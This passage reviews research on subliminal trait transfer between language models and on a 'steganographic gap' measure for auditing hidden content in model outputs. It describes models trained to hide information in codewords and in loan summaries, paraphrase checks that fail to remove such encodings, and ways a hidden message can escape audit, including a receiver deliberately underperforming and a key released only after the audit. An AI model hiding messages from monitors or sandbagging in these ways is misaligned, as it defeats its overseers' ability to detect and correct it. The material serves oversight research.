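The strength of subliminal learning varies widely. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new tasks, with students of neutral teachers as controls. In a summarisation task, a preference for whales passed to the student in nearly every case, but a preference for giraffes did not pass at all. In van der Weijden and colleagues' replication, Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

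Van der Weijden and colleagues found that the effect grew stronger when they shortened the teacher's numbers from three digits to two and then to one. They had expected it to weaken, because shorter numbers leave the teacher fewer choices. They suggest that a smaller set of possible answers concentrates the signal. Limiting the range of a teacher's outputs is therefore not a reliable defence.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a common training shortcut that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The correction's size depends on a setting called the rank. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in the full matrix. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They trained each student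 on 10,000 examples, so more data or other training settings could change this result.

Whether a student shows the teacher's trait can also depend on the opening instruction. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using an instruction that told the student it was ChatGPT. The students named wolves in up to 98% of answers when tested with the same instruction, but in about 1% when the instruction told them they were Qwen. A black-box test with the wrong opening instruction can therefore miss a trait that appears in normal use.

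*Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes a looser variant that transfers attitudes through ordinary-looking text and can work between model families. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* calls the original effect very brittle but notes that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a training run will pass on.

### Measuring what the receiver gains

In February 2026, Anwar and colleagues proposed measuring hidden content by what it lets a receiver do. Their method does not need a model of messages without hidden content. Such a model is hard to obtain for the reasoning that language models write out, because nobody knows in advance which examples are free of hidden content.

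An auditor picks a task and gives the same message to two models. The receiver may know the code. The sentinel is a trusted model with similar abilities that does not know it. Write I_rec for the improvement in the receiver's best score when it sees the message, and I_sen for the sentinel's improvement. The steganographic gap is

Δ = I_rec − I_sen,

and dividing by I_rec gives a normalised gap of 1 − I_sen/I_rec.

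If the task is to guess Mask's secret, both models are right half the time without the output. With the output, the receiver is always right, but the sentinel is still right only half the time. The gap is 0.5 and the normalised gap is 1, although no test of the output alone could detect anything.

Cachin's definition is the special case in which the task is to decide whether a message has hidden content, half of all messages do, and the receiver always answers correctly. The sentinel's best accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of messages with and without hidden content. The normalised gap is therefore 1 − TV, which equals 1 exactly when the two distributions are the same.

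Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models they had trained to use codewords while tracking a coin through a series of flips. One code used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a larger code added "East" and "West".

| Receiver's code | Sentinel's code | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | None | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | None | 0.70 |

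The gap was close to zero when the receiver and sentinel were the same model. It also shrank when a sentinel had more time to reason about the message, because the sentinel began to work out the code.

In another experiment, a model was trained to encode a loan applicant's nationality in a summary of the application. The six encodings used the summary's formatting, wording or meaning. The correct loan decision depended on nationality, so a model without that information could reach only about 70% accuracy. The receiver reached 100% with every encoding and the sentinel between 48% and 74%, so the gap was always positive.

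The same experiment shows the weakness of an existing check, in which Anthropic trains copies of a model on original and paraphrased reasoning and compares their performance. A mild paraphrase failed to remove five of the six encodings. A more aggressive one disrupted the encodings in formatting and wording but hardly affected the two in the meaning. It also distorted the content of 16% of the summaries checked, for example by turning annual expenses into monthly ones. Equal performance after paraphrasing may therefore mean that an encoding survived, and worse performance may mean that the paraphrase damaged the facts.

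### What the gap can miss

A positive gap may arise because the sentinel is less capable, so it does not prove that there is a hidden message. With one of the six encodings, the sentinel's accuracy was only 48% because the summaries had an unfamiliar style. When the sentinel first rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, and the gap fell from 52 to about 35 percentage points. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several sentinels of different ability. A receiver can also hide its advantage by deliberately doing badly on the task, though it has to estimate the sentinel's score to make its own look natural.

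The gap also depends on the task. A hidden label that identifies the model provider gives no advantage in deciding loans, so an audit based on loan decisions will not detect it. Anwar and colleagues proved that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message gives the receiver no advantage on any of them but does give an advantage on another task. Adding tasks to an audit still helps, because it can only reduce the number of messages that go undetected.

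They also proved that an audit can miss a hidden message if the audit leaves out information that the receiver will have later. Suppose the useful fact is a bit y, and a random bit w will appear on a web page after the audit. The sender hides y ⊕ w in its message. During the audit, even the receiver can extract only a random bit, so the gap is zero. Once w is public, the receiver uses it as the key to recover y, as in the Mask example.

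The method also assumes that the auditor can replay the message to both models, observe their responses safely and see the effect during the test. Subliminal learning breaks the last assumption, because the trait appears only after training. An auditor could extend the method by training two students on the same data, one built on the teacher's base model and one on a different base model, and comparing how often each shows the trait. But a difference might only mean that the other model is less susceptible, as Ministral was. The auditor would also have to know which trait to look for.
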